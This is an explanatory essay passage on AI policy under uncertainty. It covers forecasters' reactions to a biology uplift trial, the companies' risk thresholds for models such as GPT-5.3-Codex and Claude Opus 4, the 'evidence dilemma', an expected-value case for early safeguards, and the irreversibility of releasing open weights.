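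This objection is strongest against OpenAI's February 2025 prediction that its models would be able to help novices meaningfully "in the near future". By the following summer, the best available trial could not detect such help. The designations are easier to defend, because each company said only that it could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, and the trial could not rule this out either.

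After the result, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only slightly, to 0.2%. They expected novices with AI to do better over time, with 11% completing the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2030. The forecasters would put the risk at 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. They saw the biology warning as early, though nobody has measured how early.

The cyber warning was not a false alarm. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 without definitive evidence, and seven months later it had strong enough evidence to rate Astra Critical.

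### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with about 100 experts, called this problem the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. AI may advance faster than the evidence about its risks, so governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when the danger arrives or too late to reduce it.

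The results of Active Site's biology trial came out about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. If open-weight models trail the best models by three to eight months, models that anyone could download would have matched the best of mid-2025 around the time of those results or sooner. A government that waited for the results before asking for safeguards would have asked when the safeguards were about to lose much of their value.

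Acting early does not require proof that the danger is real. It requires the expected benefit to exceed the cost:

p × B > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, B is the harm the measures would prevent if it is, and C is what they cost. In the influenza scenario, the experts' estimates imply that the two measures would cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, that would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance of AI becoming that helpful would still expect the measures to save about 85 lives a year. These numbers are guesses about an event that has never happened, but they show why modest trial results weaken the case for safeguards but don't settle it.

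The International AI Safety Report described early warning systems as one way to address the problem, including rules that trigger specific measures when new evidence of risk appears. The companies' thresholds were an attempt at such a system. They work only while the tests can produce new evidence, which a saturated test cannot do.

It also matters whether a decision can be reversed. Anthropic reserved the right to move Claude Opus 4 back to ASL-2 if further study cleared it, so it could lift a mistaken precaution once better evidence arrived. By contrast, AISI points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, update safeguards or withdraw the model. If a trial shows a year later that an open-weight model gives novices serious help, the developer can do nothing about the copies people already have.
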